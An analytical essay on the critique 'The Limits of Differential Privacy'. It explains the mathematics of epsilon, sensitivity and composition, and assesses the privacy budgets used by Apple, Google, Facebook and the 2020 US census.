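# "The Limits of Differential Privacy": Josep Domingo-Ferrer's critique and how it has held up

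## The article and the definition it turns on

Differential privacy is a mathematical guarantee for computations on personal data. It limits how much the probabilities of a computation's outputs can change when one record in the data changes. If the limit is tight, nobody who sees an output can tell with much confidence what any single record contained, or whether it was there. Dwork, McSherry and colleagues introduced the idea in 2006. The journal version of their paper, *Calibrating Noise to Sensitivity in Private Data Analysis* (2017), describes a trusted server that holds a sensitive database and answers questions about it by adding random noise to the true answers. Within fifteen years of the 2006 paper, Apple and Google were applying differential privacy to data they collected from users, Facebook and the US Census Bureau were applying it to data they published, and machine learning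 researchers were using it to train neural networks.

Domingo-Ferrer, Sánchez and Blanco-Justicia (2021), in *The limits of differential privacy*, argue that most of this expansion was a mistake. The three-page opinion piece appeared in the July 2021 issue of *Communications of the ACM*, the magazine of the Association for Computing Machinery, following a preprint with the same title in November 2020. All three work on data privacy at Universitat Rovira i Virgili in Tarragona and come from the tradition of statistical disclosure control, the methods statistical offices have used to protect published data since the 1970s. They accept the definition, which they call neat, and its use for certain interactive statistical queries. For other uses, they say, a strict guarantee requires so much noise that it ruins the data, and loosening the guarantee until the data are usable gives people only nominal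 protection.

### Utility first or privacy first

The article begins by contrasting two ways of protecting data. In the utility-first approach, a statistical office picks a masking method, such as suppressing some values or adding noise to them, and then assesses the risk. *A Critical Review on the Use (and Misuse) of Differential Privacy* (Blanco-Justicia, Sánchez and colleagues, 2022), a longer paper by the same three researchers and Krishnamurty Muralidhar, explains that the office tries different settings until it finds one that keeps the data useful and brings the measured chance of re-identifying somebody below a threshold. In the privacy-first approach, which computer scientists proposed in the late 1990s, the office first sets a condition that the output must meet. That condition determines how much masking the data need, and the office finds out at the end how useful the result is.

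K-anonymity was the first widely accepted privacy-first condition. It requires each record to share its identifying attributes with at least k minus 1 others, so an outsider looking for a particular person has at best a one-in-k chance of picking the right record. But deciding which attributes count as identifying requires guessing what outsiders know.

Guesses about what an attacker knows or will find out have a poor record. In *A Firm Foundation for Private Data Analysis*, Dwork describes how a researcher found the medical records of the governor of Massachusetts in an "anonymized" file by matching birth date, sex and zip code against the voter rolls. Published statistics can also reveal personal data. In *The Philosophy of Differential Privacy*, Bowen and Garfinkel (2021) imagine an agency that reports three residents on a city block, with a median age of 30 and a mean of 44. About thirty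 combinations of ages fit. A month later, a newspaper runs a picture of the city's oldest resident, who lives on that block and has just turned 80. Now the ages can only be 22, 30 and 80. The agency could not have accounted for the newspaper when it measured the risk at publication. Differential privacy makes no assumption about an attacker's present or future knowledge, and Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues grant it this advantage over the k-anonymity family.

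### The guarantee and what it costs

A randomized computation K satisfies epsilon-differential privacy if, for every two datasets D and D′ that differ in one record, and for every set S of possible outputs,

Pr[K(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[K(D′) ∈ S].

The number epsilon (ε), also called the privacy budget, sets the limit, and a smaller epsilon gives more privacy. Suppose an insurer consults a database before deciding whom to cover, and would turn a certain woman down with probability 10% if her record were missing. Including her record can raise that probability to at most about 11% if epsilon is 0.1, or about 27% if epsilon is 1.

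The amount of noise needed depends on the question's sensitivity, Δ, which is the most that one record can change the exact answer. The usual method draws noise from the Laplace distribution, a symmetric curve that peaks at zero and whose density at distance z falls off as e^(−|z|/b), where b is the scale of the noise. Changing one record then changes the density at any given output by a factor of at most e^(Δ/b). Setting b to Δ/ε, the sensitivity divided by epsilon, makes that factor e^ε, which is the most the definition allows.

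In a dataset of 10,000 people with incomes between 0 and 100,000, changing one person's income can move the mean by at most 100,000/10,000 = 10. With epsilon set to 1, the mean therefore needs noise of scale 10, which nobody studying incomes would notice. A named person's income can change by as much as 100,000, so a query for it needs noise of scale 100,000. The noisy answer will miss the truth by more than 50,000 about six times in ten, and it will often be negative. *The Limits of Differential Privacy* bases its case about record-level data on this difference. It argues that publishing or collecting microdata (data with one record per person) amounts to answering an "identity query" for every record, and identity queries have the highest possible sensitivity.

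The two noise levels give the same protection. An attacker who knows the other 9,999 incomes can multiply the noisy mean by 10,000 and subtract the sum of those incomes, but he is left with the last income plus noise of scale 100,000. The mean needs less noise because it hardly depends on any one person's income.

Noisy records are also more useful together than they look individually. An analyst who averages all 10,000 of them recovers the mean with a typical error of about 1,400. That is a hundred times the error of the noisy mean, but tolerable when incomes run to tens of thousands, and with a million people it would drop to about 140. Dwork makes the same comparison for counts. The error grows with the square root of the number of respondents when each randomizes his own answer, but stays constant when noise is added to the finished count. Adding attributes hurts accuracy more, because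 a record with ten attributes has to split one person's privacy budget among them, which multiplies every one of these errors by ten. The article's description of utility as "very poor" is therefore fair for small samples with many attributes, but much less so for a single question put to millions.

The budget must also cover releases over time, because the epsilons of several releases about the same people add up, a rule called sequential composition. Publishing mean income in two years at epsilon 1 each gives a person in both datasets a total epsilon of 2. To keep the total at 1, splitting it equally gives each release epsilon 0.5, which doubles the noise. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues count this as a shortcoming because no one can keep collecting data from the same people indefinitely under a fixed budget. Bowen and Garfinkel count the same rule among the definition's main advantages.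 It is hard to see the rule itself as a defect, because anyone allowed to repeat a query with fresh noise each time can average the noise away. Older methods also leak information through repeated publication, but they have no way to measure the total loss.

### How small epsilon has to be

Randomized response, a survey method from the 1960s in which each person answers truthfully only with a set probability, illustrates what epsilon means. For a yes/no question, the method satisfies the definition when that probability is e^ε/(1 + e^ε).

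| Epsilon | Chance of a true answer | Largest ratio between output probabilities |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 52.5% | 1.1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 |
| ln 3 (about 1.1) | 75% | 3 |
| 6 | 99.75% | 403 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 2,981 |
| 14 | all but about one in a million | 1.2 million |

The row for ln 3 corresponds to the classic two-coin version of randomized response. The respondent flips a coin. On tails he answers truthfully, and on heads he flips again and reports whatever the second coin shows. At epsilon 1, he can still quite plausibly deny that a "yes" was true, but at 6 or 14, values that the article reports for Apple's operating systems, he can hardly do so. Blanco-Justicia and colleagues use the figure for epsilon 8 to argue that such a budget "basically amounts to no disclosure protection".

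That is right for randomized response, but not for every computation with the same epsilon, because randomized response uses all the privacy loss that epsilon allows and releases each person's answer separately. A large epsilon does less damage when only an aggregate such as a mean is released. At epsilon 8, the mean of the 10,000 incomes would carry noise of scale 1.25. An attacker who knew all the other incomes could then estimate the last one with noise of scale 12,500, which is a real leak. An attacker without that knowledge would learn almost nothing about any one person.

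Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues hold practice to a standard of epsilon at most 1, which they credit to Dwork and Roth's 2014 textbook, *The Algorithmic Foundations of Differential Privacy*. In their 2022 paper they credit it instead to a 2011 article by Dwork, which does not state a firm rule. Dwork calls the choice of epsilon "a social question" and says the field tended to think of values such as 0.01, 0.1, "or in some cases, ln 2 or ln 3". Since ln 3 is slightly above 1, the threshold is a reasonable summary of what the inventors had in mind, but not an exact one. The mathematics has no cutoff at 1 either. Protection weakens smoothly as epsilon grows, so a system at 2 gives a stronger guarantee than one at 14, even though both exceed the threshold.

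### Does the definition assume independent records?

The article also claims, in a parenthesis, that differential privacy "assumes all records in the database are independent". If that were so, the guarantee would not hold for families, friends and everyone else whose data resemble somebody else's. The main source for this claim is a 2011 paper by Daniel Kifer and Ashwin Machanavajjhala, *No Free Lunch in Data Privacy*. They think a privacy definition should hide the evidence that a person took part in the process that generated the data. When records are related, some of that evidence is in other people's records, so hiding one record does not hide all of it. They conclude that a single record contains all the evidence only when records are independent.

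In *SoK: Differential Privacy as a Causal Property*, Tschantz, Sen and Datta give the example of Ada and her son Byron, who are both considering joining a survey about a genetic disease. Ada's condition influences Byron's, so if both take part, her condition affects the published result through his answer as well as her own. The total effect can be as large as 2ε. The limit for larger groups follows from the definition of differential privacy. If ten relatives always share a trait, the limit on what a release may reveal about the trait is e^(10ε), so an ε of 0.1 protects the shared trait about as well as an ε of 1 protects a trait of one individual.

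None of this contradicts the definition, as Tschantz and colleagues explain. The phrase "when one record changes" has two readings. On the causal reading, someone replaces Ada's answer in the database and leaves Byron's alone. The output probabilities then change by a factor of at most e^ε, however closely the two answers are related. On the associative reading, an observer learns Ada's answer, revises his beliefs about Byron's, and recalculates the output probabilities. The e^ε bound can then fail, and restoring it requires an assumption such as independence. Tschantz and colleagues prove that the bound on the causal reading follows from the definition with no assumption about the data.

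The two sides had already argued about this publicly in 2016. In *Differential Privacy is Vulnerable to Correlated Data*, a post on a Princeton blog, Mittal, Changchang Liu and Supriyo Chakraborty reported an attack on location data from the social network Gowalla. They used users' friendships to infer sensitive locations from differentially private answers, and attributed the attack's success to an implicit assumption that the data are independent. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, replied in a comment, "This isn't true." He wrote that the guarantee conceals the data that come from a person and has never covered everything others can work out about that person. If a study shows that smoking is bad for most people, it probably tells you something about a particular smoker, and staying out of the study would not have helped that smoker. Mittal answered that in social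 or genetic data, withholding one's own record often doesn't keep the information private, and that users may expect more protection than they get.

Both are right about different things, and the article's parenthesis conflates them. It is false as a statement about the definition but sound as a warning to people with relatives in the same database. Damien Desfontaines adds in his thesis, *Lowering the cost of anonymization*, that the causal reading does not resolve every difficulty with correlated data if the definition is weakened to assume an attacker with only partial knowledge. That is not the definition Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues discuss, however. Their main objections do not depend on the parenthesis, because they rest on sensitivity, composition, and the fact that hiding one record is not enough when a person has contributed many.

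### Reception

The magazine's web page shows no reader comments under the article, and nobody seems to have published a letter or a point-by-point reply in 2021 or 2022. Defenders answered similar arguments elsewhere. In November 2021, Bowen and Garfinkel, both former Census Bureau employees, began a piece in the *Notices of the American Mathematical Society* with "Differential privacy is under attack", referring to critics who thought its noise ruined published statistics. They answer that epsilon is adjustable. The definition doesn't set a safe value, so policymakers have to choose how much privacy to give up for how much accuracy. Bowen and Garfinkel argue that differential privacy can deliver accurate data, because an infinite epsilon allows the confidential data to be published unchanged.

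That last step does not address the critics' objection. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues accept that a large enough epsilon gives accurate data, but they doubt that any epsilon gives both accurate data and meaningful protection. If no value of epsilon counts as safe, users learn very little from being told that a product "uses differential privacy", and Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues make a similar complaint.

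The article bases its claim that data at epsilon 1 or below are of little use on *Fool's Gold*, a 2014 law review article by Jane Bambauer, Rathindra Sarathy and Muralidhar, who later joined the three authors. In a blog post, *An exercise in careful misreading*, Anand Sarwate objected that *Fool's Gold* treats one method, adding noise to the answer, as the whole definition of differential privacy. He also pointed out that an analyst who knows the distribution of the noise can calculate how far off an answer is likely to be. He agreed with the broader conclusion that differential privacy is probably not the best solution for every data-sharing problem.

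His objection applies to the identity-query argument too. Suppose we count how many of the 10,000 incomes fall into each of ten equal bands. Changing one income can move one person from one band to another, so the set of counts has sensitivity 2. At epsilon 1, each count therefore needs noise of scale 2, while the average band contains 1,000 people. Anyone can draw 10,000 artificial incomes from the noisy counts without further privacy loss, by what Bowen and Garfinkel present as the post-processing theorem. The result looks like microdata and follows the true distribution of incomes closely, but it can't be used to answer identity queries because none of its records belongs to a real person.

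This works very well with one attribute, but ten attributes of ten bands each produce ten billion cells for 10,000 people. Nearly all the cells are empty, and the noise swamps the counts. More sophisticated methods can preserve a chosen set of statistics in such data, but Dwork says explicitly that no published table, artificial or not, can safely give very accurate answers to too many different questions.

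## Apple and Google: collecting data from users

When a company collects data with differential privacy, each phone or browser usually adds the noise itself, so the company never receives the true answer and users need not trust its servers. In *The Limits of Differential Privacy*, Domingo-Ferrer and two colleagues argue that Apple and Google use epsilons too large to protect anybody: 6 in macOS, 14 in iOS 10, 43 in some beta versions, and up to 9 in RAPPOR, Google's system for collecting statistics from the Chrome browser. The researchers also argue that both companies avoid adding up the privacy losses when they collect data from the same people repeatedly, and consider this the more harmful fault.

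### Where the figures come from

The Apple figures come from a *Wired* story of September 2017 about a study published the week before, *Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*. Apple had announced in June 2016 that it would use differential privacy, without giving its epsilons. Tang, Korolova and colleagues (2017) worked them out by decompiling the code, following it in a debugger as it ran, and reading the configuration files and the database where a Mac keeps noisy records before sending them. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues are therefore wrong to describe the values as "declared by Apple".

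The configuration files set an epsilon for each record and a daily allowance of records for each kind of data:

| Kind of data | Epsilon per record | Records per day | Epsilon per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Emojis | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Search suggestions | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | | 16 |

Macs did not yet send data about links into apps, which leaves a daily total epsilon of 6. iPhones did, but their slightly older settings allowed only one new word a day, which gives 14. The figure of 43 is for a test version of iOS 11, not iOS 10. In that version, the daily limit for emojis rose from 1 to 20, and a new category for websites visited in Safari had a limit of 10, so the total rose by at least 29.

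All these totals are per day, and no single record had an epsilon above 2. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues omit "per day" from the figures, which makes Apple's limit look stricter than it was. They also omit it from their paraphrase of Frank McSherry, whom they report as calling values as high as 14 pointless. According to 9to5Mac's summary of the *Wired* story, he said, "Using an epsilon value of 14 per day strikes me as relatively pointless". He also said that anything much bigger than one is not very reassuring, so the paraphrase doesn't misstate his general view.

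McSherry gave the example of a medical condition that affects one person in a million. After one day's upload, he said, Apple's analysts could be 50% sure that a user had it, and after two days almost certain. The arithmetic is right for the worst case, since e^14 is about 1.2 million, enough to turn odds of one in a million into roughly even odds. But this requires the whole day's privacy budget to go to that one fact. In the Mac settings that Tang and colleagues examined, health data was limited to two records a week at epsilon 1 each. At that rate analysts would need at least seven weeks to reach even odds, and the records covered which types of health data people used, not their diagnoses.

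### Adding up the days

Apple renewed the privacy budget every day, and any unused part carried over. At 16 a day, the permitted privacy loss reaches 480 after 30 days and 5,840 after a year. Neither total guarantees any practical protection, because capping a ratio of probabilities at e^480 rules out almost nothing.

The sum is an upper bound on what the reports could leak, so Apple did not necessarily learn that much about anyone. The leak would approach that bound only if a user used up every allowance, all the reports concerned the same fact, and somebody knew which reports came from the same device. Someone who types the same rare emoji every day comes closer to it than someone whose emojis vary, because fresh noise added to the same answer each time averages out.

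Apple told *Wired* that the researchers had added up epsilons for different kinds of data as if Apple could correlate them, which it said it did not do. It also said that it built no profiles of individuals over time and threw away IP addresses. *Learning with Privacy at Scale*, a technical account by Apple's engineers from later in 2017, describes reports that carry no device identifier and a server that discards the connection between records and shuffles their order. The researchers replied that users would have to trust Apple to do all this, when differential privacy was supposed to make such trust unnecessary.

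That reply seems right to me about what Apple had promised, but it doesn't show that users were harmed. Access Now, a digital rights group, reached a similarly mixed conclusion in its November 2017 analysis, *Differential privacy, part 3*. Apple kept data for up to three months, so it might use several weeks of one person's reports in the same analysis, and the group thought that renewing the privacy budget defeated much of its purpose. But the group also thought that even malicious employees would find it nearly impossible to learn much about a single user.

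Much of the disagreement concerns the privacy unit, which is what the guarantee hides. Apple's engineers describe their guarantee as "event-level", where an event might be typing one emoji. In *Differential Privacy in Practice*, Dwork, Kohli and Mulligan (2019) show how little this can cover. If a film service protects each viewing separately, the guarantee hides any one film a customer watches, but not a habit of watching a great deal of pornography. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues want protection for the person, which a privacy budget that resets daily can't provide.

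### What RAPPOR does about repetition

Google's engineers dealt with repeated reports differently. *RAPPOR* (Erlingsson, Pihur and Korolova, 2014) describes a system in which the browser first converts a value, such as the address of the user's homepage, into a string of bits. It uses a small number h of hash functions to map the value to positions in the string, and sets the bits at those positions to 1. For each bit, the browser then keeps the true value with probability 1 − f and otherwise replaces it with the result of a coin flip. It stores this noisy string, the "permanent" response, and reuses it whenever the same value comes up. Before each report it adds a second layer of fresh noise, because an unchanging string would let an observer track the browser.

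Anyone who gathers enough reports can average away the second layer and recover the stored string. But the first layer never changes, so further reports reveal nothing more about the true value. The total loss for one value stays below

ε∞ = 2h × ln((1 − f/2)/(f/2)),

however many reports the browser sends. For Chrome homepages, Google used two hash functions and f = 0.75, which gives a lifetime limit of about 2.04. Ordinary randomized response has no such limit. If a person answers the same yes/no question 100 times with fresh coins at epsilon ln 3, and 75 answers are "yes", the chance that the truth is "no" is about 10⁻²⁴.

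A changed value gets a new stored response with its own limit, so ten successive homepages would allow a total privacy loss of about 20. Erlingsson and colleagues acknowledge this problem. They say that the guarantee weakens only slightly if a value changes very slowly, but that someone who reported his age in days every day would eventually disclose it completely, because each new value points to the same date of birth. They recommend spreading a fixed privacy budget over time for related values that change rapidly, with a small part for each report.

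According to Access Now, which inspected Chrome's public code, the browser did not limit the total privacy loss across different values or closely related statistics. For example, when a user dismissed a website's banner advertising an app, Chrome reported the site's address under two separate budgets. Access Now found 135 statistics that Chrome could report, 107 with a permanent budget of 4.39 per value and 28 with 7.78. (The formula gives these figures for two hash functions and f = 0.5 or 0.25.) Reporting one value for each statistic would already permit a loss of about 690, which Apple's allowance of 16 a day would reach in six weeks.

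Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues summarize Google's approach as applying sequential composition only to values that have not changed since the previous collection. This misdescribes RAPPOR, Google's mechanism, which stores a response for each value and so caps the privacy loss from collecting an unchanged value repeatedly. The previous collection doesn't matter either, since a user who alternates between two homepages gets only two stored responses. But they are right that nobody totals the losses when values change. This gap is serious for data such as location but small for homepages, which most people seldom change. Apple's design was weaker on this point, since the Macs in the 2017 study added fresh noise to an emoji each time the user typed it.

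Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues give no source for the claim that Google used epsilons "up to 9". They cite an Access Now piece for Google's handling of repetition, but the highest budget in that piece is 7.78. That budget is a permanent limit for one value, so it is not directly comparable to Apple's 14.

The homepage study also counts against the view in "The Limits of Differential Privacy" that a safe epsilon leaves the data nearly useless. A single report had an epsilon of 0.53, well below the paper's threshold of 1, although the lifetime limit was about 2. With reports from about 14 million browsers, Google's engineers could identify homepages shared by more than about 14,000 browsers. They found 31 unexpected ones, which gave them a useful lead on software that hijacks browser settings. They could not detect rare homepages, and a smaller company would have struggled to detect any. In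 a simulation with an epsilon of ln 3, a million reports reproduced a bell curve closely, but 10,000 were too noisy to show its shape.

### Can a large epsilon protect anyone?

Cynthia Dwork, one of the inventors of differential privacy, and her colleagues share much of the complaint. In 2016 they interviewed 11 people at the seven organizations they knew to be using differential privacy, and found no agreement on how to choose epsilon. One organization had a total budget of 0.1, which an interviewee admitted was arbitrary, and another was considering 1, 2 or 4 over a year. Only one of the methods they heard about started from the protection people needed; the others put usefulness first. They warn that a large epsilon can amount to "privacy theatre", and that budgets that reset can also offer little or no privacy. They propose a law requiring organizations to enter their epsilons, privacy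 units and rates of privacy loss in a public "Epsilon Registry".

Cyffers (2025), in *Setting ε is not the Issue in Differential Privacy*, objects to treating the choice of epsilon as a special weakness of differential privacy, because privacy risk is hard to estimate under any method. A method without an epsilon only hides the difficulty. For example, two k-anonymous releases of the same data can together identify a person whom neither identifies alone. Cyffers argues that anyone who claims to protect data without differential privacy should have to justify the claim. This is a good answer to people who would replace differential privacy with an older method, but a guarantee with a large epsilon is still weak.

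Cyffers also argues that a large epsilon can still protect users when there are many possible answers. Suppose a phone reports one of 3,790 emojis. It sends the true one with probability e^ε/(3,789 + e^ε) and otherwise sends a different one chosen at random.

| Epsilon | Chance that the reported emoji is the true one |
|---|---|
| ln 3 (about 1.1) | 0.08% |
| 6 | 10% |
| 9 | 68% |
| 9.3 | 75% |
| 14 | 99.7% |

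At an epsilon of 6, a yes/no answer would be true 99.75% of the time, but a reported emoji would be wrong nine times in ten. Cyffers points out that the emoji becomes as reliable as an answer in the classic two-coin survey only at an epsilon of about 9.3. So the argument works for Apple's 6 and to some extent for Google's supposed 9, but it can't justify 14, let alone 43.

Even at an epsilon of 6, the protection depends on what the observer already knows. Suppose he is sure that the user typed one of two particular emojis. Nine reports in ten will show some third emoji, and he will learn nothing from them. But if a report shows one of his two candidates, the odds are 403 to 1 that it is the true one. He can learn even more if he can link 30 reports of the same emoji, because the true one will appear about three times on average, whereas the wrong ones will rarely appear even twice. Defenders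 of differential privacy join its critics in objecting to budgets that renew themselves. Cyffers cites Apple's allowance of 16 a day as an example of "privacy-washing".

Apple's real mechanism is also less revealing than the table suggests. In the version Apple documented in 2017, with an epsilon of 4 and a dictionary of 2,600 emojis, the phone picks one of 65,536 hash functions at random and uses it to assign the emoji to one of 1,024 positions. It then creates a string of 1,024 bits with a 1 at that position and 0s elsewhere, flips each bit with probability 1/(e² + 1), or about 12%, and sends the result. A typical report contains over a hundred 1s, and roughly 310 wrong emojis fit it as well as the true one. The server must combine reports from a great many phones to estimate how popular each emoji is.

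Damien Desfontaines is more pragmatic. In *What's up with all these large privacy budgets?*, he grants that an epsilon of 7 looks bad, since it could turn a 10% suspicion into more than 99% certainty. But he would "rather have a large privacy budget than an infinite one", and he thinks organizations usually choose an infinite one instead. Access Now thought Chrome's likely alternative was to send the same statistics without noise. A company could also decide not to collect the data, though, and a reassuring label may make that less likely.

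### What the companies use now

There is still no official registry, but Desfontaines maintains *A list of real-world uses of differential privacy*. For Apple he converts the documented limits into daily ones:

| Apple feature | Epsilon per user per day |
|---|---|
| New words for the keyboard | 16 |
| Websites that play video automatically | 16 |
| Search suggestions | 8 |
| Websites that crash Safari or drain the battery | 8 |
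| Emojis | 4 |
| Types of health data in use | 2 |

Someone who used up every allowance would reach an epsilon of 54 in a day, more than the 43 that alarmed people in 2017. Desfontaines notes that removing identifiers and shuffling the reports should give a better guarantee against anyone who sees only the shuffled collection, but he gives no figure. Apple has published an epsilon of 1 and a delta (a small allowance for exceeding the epsilon limit) of 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ for a newer system that learns which scenes people like to photograph. It has not said whether this guarantee covers one photo or everything from one person, so the figures can't be compared with those in the table.

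Apple extended the approach to its AI features in 2025. MacStories reported that Apple polls randomly chosen devices that share analytics to find out whether a particular fragment of text has appeared on them. The devices answer anonymously and sometimes at random, so Apple can see a term only if hundreds of people use it. Apple said at the time that it did not train its foundation models on users' private data or interactions. But from iOS 27, it asks users for permission to train on their data, according to AppleInsider's *Apple has altered course on using customer data to train its AI* (2026).

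Google has retired RAPPOR. To find new words for its Gboard keyboard, it now uses an epsilon of 10 for the data that leaves each phone. This corresponds to an epsilon of 0.32, with a delta of 10⁻¹⁰, for the combined data. The second figure is lower because each noisy report is mixed with many others, so it does not apply against anyone who can see a single person's report. Both figures are for one word, but a user may contribute up to 60 words in 60 days. Adding up the epsilons gives a limit of about 19 for all 60 words in the combined data and 600 for the separate reports. Microsoft uses a lower epsilon of 1.67 for data on how long Windows users spend in each app, but this covers only six hours, so a full day comes to 6.7.

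## Facebook and the US Census: releasing data

*The Limits of Differential Privacy* argues most broadly that differential privacy is ill-suited to releasing microdata to outsiders. If publishing a record is equivalent to answering an identity query, a safe epsilon makes the file nearly useless, while a large one leaves it unprotected. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues add that differentially private microdata contradict the purpose of the definition, which is to keep anyone's presence in the data from being noticed, because individual-level records come from real people.

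Artificial records drawn from noisy totals, like the artificial incomes described earlier, aren't answers to identity queries. They also avoid the contradiction, because removing a person from the original data changes the probability of any given artificial file only within the limit set by epsilon.

The practical difficulty remains, because artificial records are only as good as the totals used to generate them. If an agency never measured how income varies with illness, its file can't show that reliably. Desfontaines lists two such files. Israel's Ministry of Health released artificial records of 2014 live births with an epsilon of 9.98, and Microsoft and the International Organization for Migration released artificial records of human trafficking cases with an epsilon of 12. In the worst case, an epsilon of 9.98 could turn odds of one in a thousand into more than 20 to 1. Both projects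 show that such files are possible, but their epsilons are far above the article's limit of 1.

### The Facebook dataset

Facebook's dataset for social scientists contained counts. Each row gave the number of people in one group, such as American women aged 18 to 24 with a certain political leaning, who had viewed, clicked or shared a particular link in a particular month. Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues include Facebook among the companies that collect or release microdata (individual records), but their argument about such records doesn't apply to these counts.

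Facebook began the project in April 2018 with Social Science One, an academic-run organization that vetted the researchers. *Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (Kifer, Messing and colleagues, 2020) reports that the partners first planned to use k-anonymity, but switched to differential privacy when privacy experts objected that k-anonymity gave no substantive guarantee. The academics were not enthusiastic about the change. Social Science One explained in *Unprecedented Facebook URLs Dataset now Available for Academic Research* that it had agreed to differential privacy to comply with "Facebook's interpretation of the applicable privacy laws".

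The first differentially private version, released in September 2019, was a disappointment. Social Science One said it covered about 32 million links with 544 million values. Francis (2020), in *Dear Differential Privacy*, compared it with the July 2018 plan to release exact counts by week, region, gender, political leaning and five-year age group. This version left out all the demographic information and nearly everything about time and place, and every count had added noise with a standard deviation of 200. Francis wrote to the twelve groups that had won grants to use the data. The four that replied were all essentially unable to do the research they had proposed. Francis, who co-founded a company that sells a rival method, wanted the project to drop differential privacy.

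Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues report this episode accurately, except that they say the 2018 version was "released". According to Francis's timeline, Facebook only published a description of it, so nobody knows how well it would have worked or whether anyone could have attacked it.

The second version appeared in February 2020, with about 38 million links, more than 10 trillion values, and the demographic groups restored. The article's claim that it is unclear which epsilon Facebook used is wrong for this version. The codebook gives the standard deviation of the noise for each column, which is 2,228 for views, and the number of views contributed by a user at the 99th percentile, which is 51,914. Removing that user would change 51,914 counts by 1 each, a combined distance of √51,914, or about 228. The standard deviation of the noise is roughly ten times as large. *Exact Privacy Analysis of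 the Gaussian Sparse Histogram Mechanism* (Karrer, Kifer and colleagues, 2022) uses these figures to calculate an epsilon of 0.349 with a delta of 10⁻⁵.

Desfontaines gives an epsilon of 0.41 for each type of action, because he uses a looser conversion. For all types together he gives 1.69, which covers 96.6% of users. He also points out that Facebook did not account for two preliminary steps, finding the 99th percentile and discarding links with too few public shares. In the second step, Facebook added Laplace noise of scale 5 to the number of shares, which by itself implies an epsilon of 0.2 for one person's share of one link.

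The privacy unit was a single action, such as one user viewing one link. Kifer and colleagues, most of whom advised Facebook on its data releases, call this a "principled compromise" and say that protecting everything about a user would be much better. Facebook's choice of noise comes closer to that, because it protects all of a typical user's views at once. Protection is weaker for the most active 1%. Someone with ten times as many views as the user at the 99th percentile would have an epsilon of about 1.2 for views alone. Kifer and colleagues warn that very active users may be the ones who most need privacy. They also warn that a company could accidentally weaken the guarantee by adding millions of inactive accounts to the data, which would push real users above the 99th percentile.

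Meta's *URL Shares FAQ* overstates the protection when it promises to thwart any attack that reveals "anything about the information users shared", because hiding each action separately does not always hide a pattern across many actions. Still, Meta's guarantee is much stronger than the one Apple's daily budgets provide, and it resolves much of the objection that protecting one record is not enough when a person has contributed many.

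#### What the noise did to the research

The noise still limited what researchers could learn from the data. Each link had 126 rows for every month in the United States, one for each combination of age, gender and political leaning. Adding those rows to estimate how many Americans saw a link in one month gives a total with a standard deviation of about 25,000. That is tolerable for a link that millions of people saw, but it hides almost everything about a link that 10,000 saw. Most individual rows contain hardly any information. Karrer and colleagues found that about 38 million of roughly 200 billion American rows, or about one in 5,000, had more than 14,022 noisy views.

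Averages over many links are much less noisy. For 1,000 links, the standard deviation of the noise in the average monthly total falls to about 800 views. *Uncovering the structure of the French media ecosystem* (2021), which used the data to measure the popularity of news sources, judged the noise low enough for reliable estimates.

Regressions need more care because using noisy view counts to predict something else makes the relationship look weaker than it is. When the noise has the same variance as the true values, the estimated slope is half what it should be. Evans and King (2022), in *Statistically Valid Inferences from Differentially Private Data Releases*, developed a correction that uses the published noise levels to remove this bias, but the standard errors are larger than they would be with the original data.

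Facebook included a link only if it had about 100 public shares, and this rule seriously distorted the data, separately from any effect of the noise. Allen, Mobius and colleagues (2021), in *Examining potential bias in large-scale censored data*, found that 10% of American clicks in the Facebook data for December 2018 went to fake news sites, compared with 2.5% in a representative panel of internet users. They traced most of the difference to the sharing rule. In a sample of links from the panel, Facebook's dataset contained 84% of the fake news links but only 23% of the links that were not news. The rule is a form of suppression, one of the traditional methods that critics of differential privacy prefer. Allen and colleagues recommended dropping it and relying entirely on differential privacy. The 2018 plan had a similar rule, with a threshold of 20 users.

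### The 2020 census

The US Census Bureau's system works much like the synthetic files described above. It first counts people by characteristics such as age and race, at every level from the nation down to the census block, and adds noise to the counts. It then replaces the noisy counts with nearby whole, non-negative numbers that are consistent with one another, so that the counts for a county's blocks add up to the county's total. It uses these numbers to build a file with one artificial record per person, and produces the published tables from that file. Separate systems produce some of the later, more detailed tables.

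The Bureau keeps its accounts in rho (ρ), a measure suited to noise from a bell curve. Rhos add up across releases, and a standard formula converts them to an epsilon for any chosen delta:

ε = ρ + 2√(ρ × ln(1/δ)).

Applying it to the rhos that Desfontaines lists, with a delta of 10⁻⁵, gives the following values:

| 2020 census release | Rho | Epsilon |
|---|---|---|
| Redistricting data | 2.63 | 13.6 |
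| Demographic and housing tables: people | 4.96 | 20.1 |
| Demographic and housing tables: households | 7.7 | 26.5 |
| Detailed tables, part A | 19.776 | 50.0 |
| Detailed tables, part B | 17.79 | 46.4 |
| Supplemental tables | 2.515 | 13.3 |

In June 2021 the Bureau announced an epsilon of 19.61 for the redistricting data, 17.14 for people and 2.47 for housing units. This is higher than the 13.6 in the table mainly because the Bureau chose a much smaller delta, 10⁻¹⁰. With that delta, the first three releases have a combined epsilon of about 53. *How to Get Actual Privacy and Utility from Privacy Models* (Domingo-Ferrer and Sánchez, 2025) gives a consistent figure of "more than 50", taken from a Bureau document of April 2023. The combined epsilon of all six releases exceeds 100 even with the larger delta. Desfontaines notes that the Bureau compares datasets by replacing one record with another,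 which makes its figures look somewhat worse than those of projects that add or remove a record.

These numbers are far outside the range that the inventors of differential privacy had in mind. But they are worst-case limits on what an attacker could learn by combining every table at every geographic level, and any one table uses only a small part of the budget. If 1% of the redistricting budget went to one set of counts, each count would have noise with a standard deviation of about 6. A block with 10 people of a certain group could easily appear to have 4 or 16, while the count for a county with 100,000 would hardly change.

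Making the numbers consistent also biases them. Noise is as likely to raise a count as to lower it, so it cancels out in large sums. But when the system replaces negative counts with zeros, empty cells gain people on average. With a standard deviation of 6, a thousand empty cells would gain about 2,400 people, and the system must take them from fuller cells to match the state's total. Facebook avoided this problem by leaving negative counts in its data. The Bureau later published the noisy counts for its main files too, so researchers can work without the adjustments.

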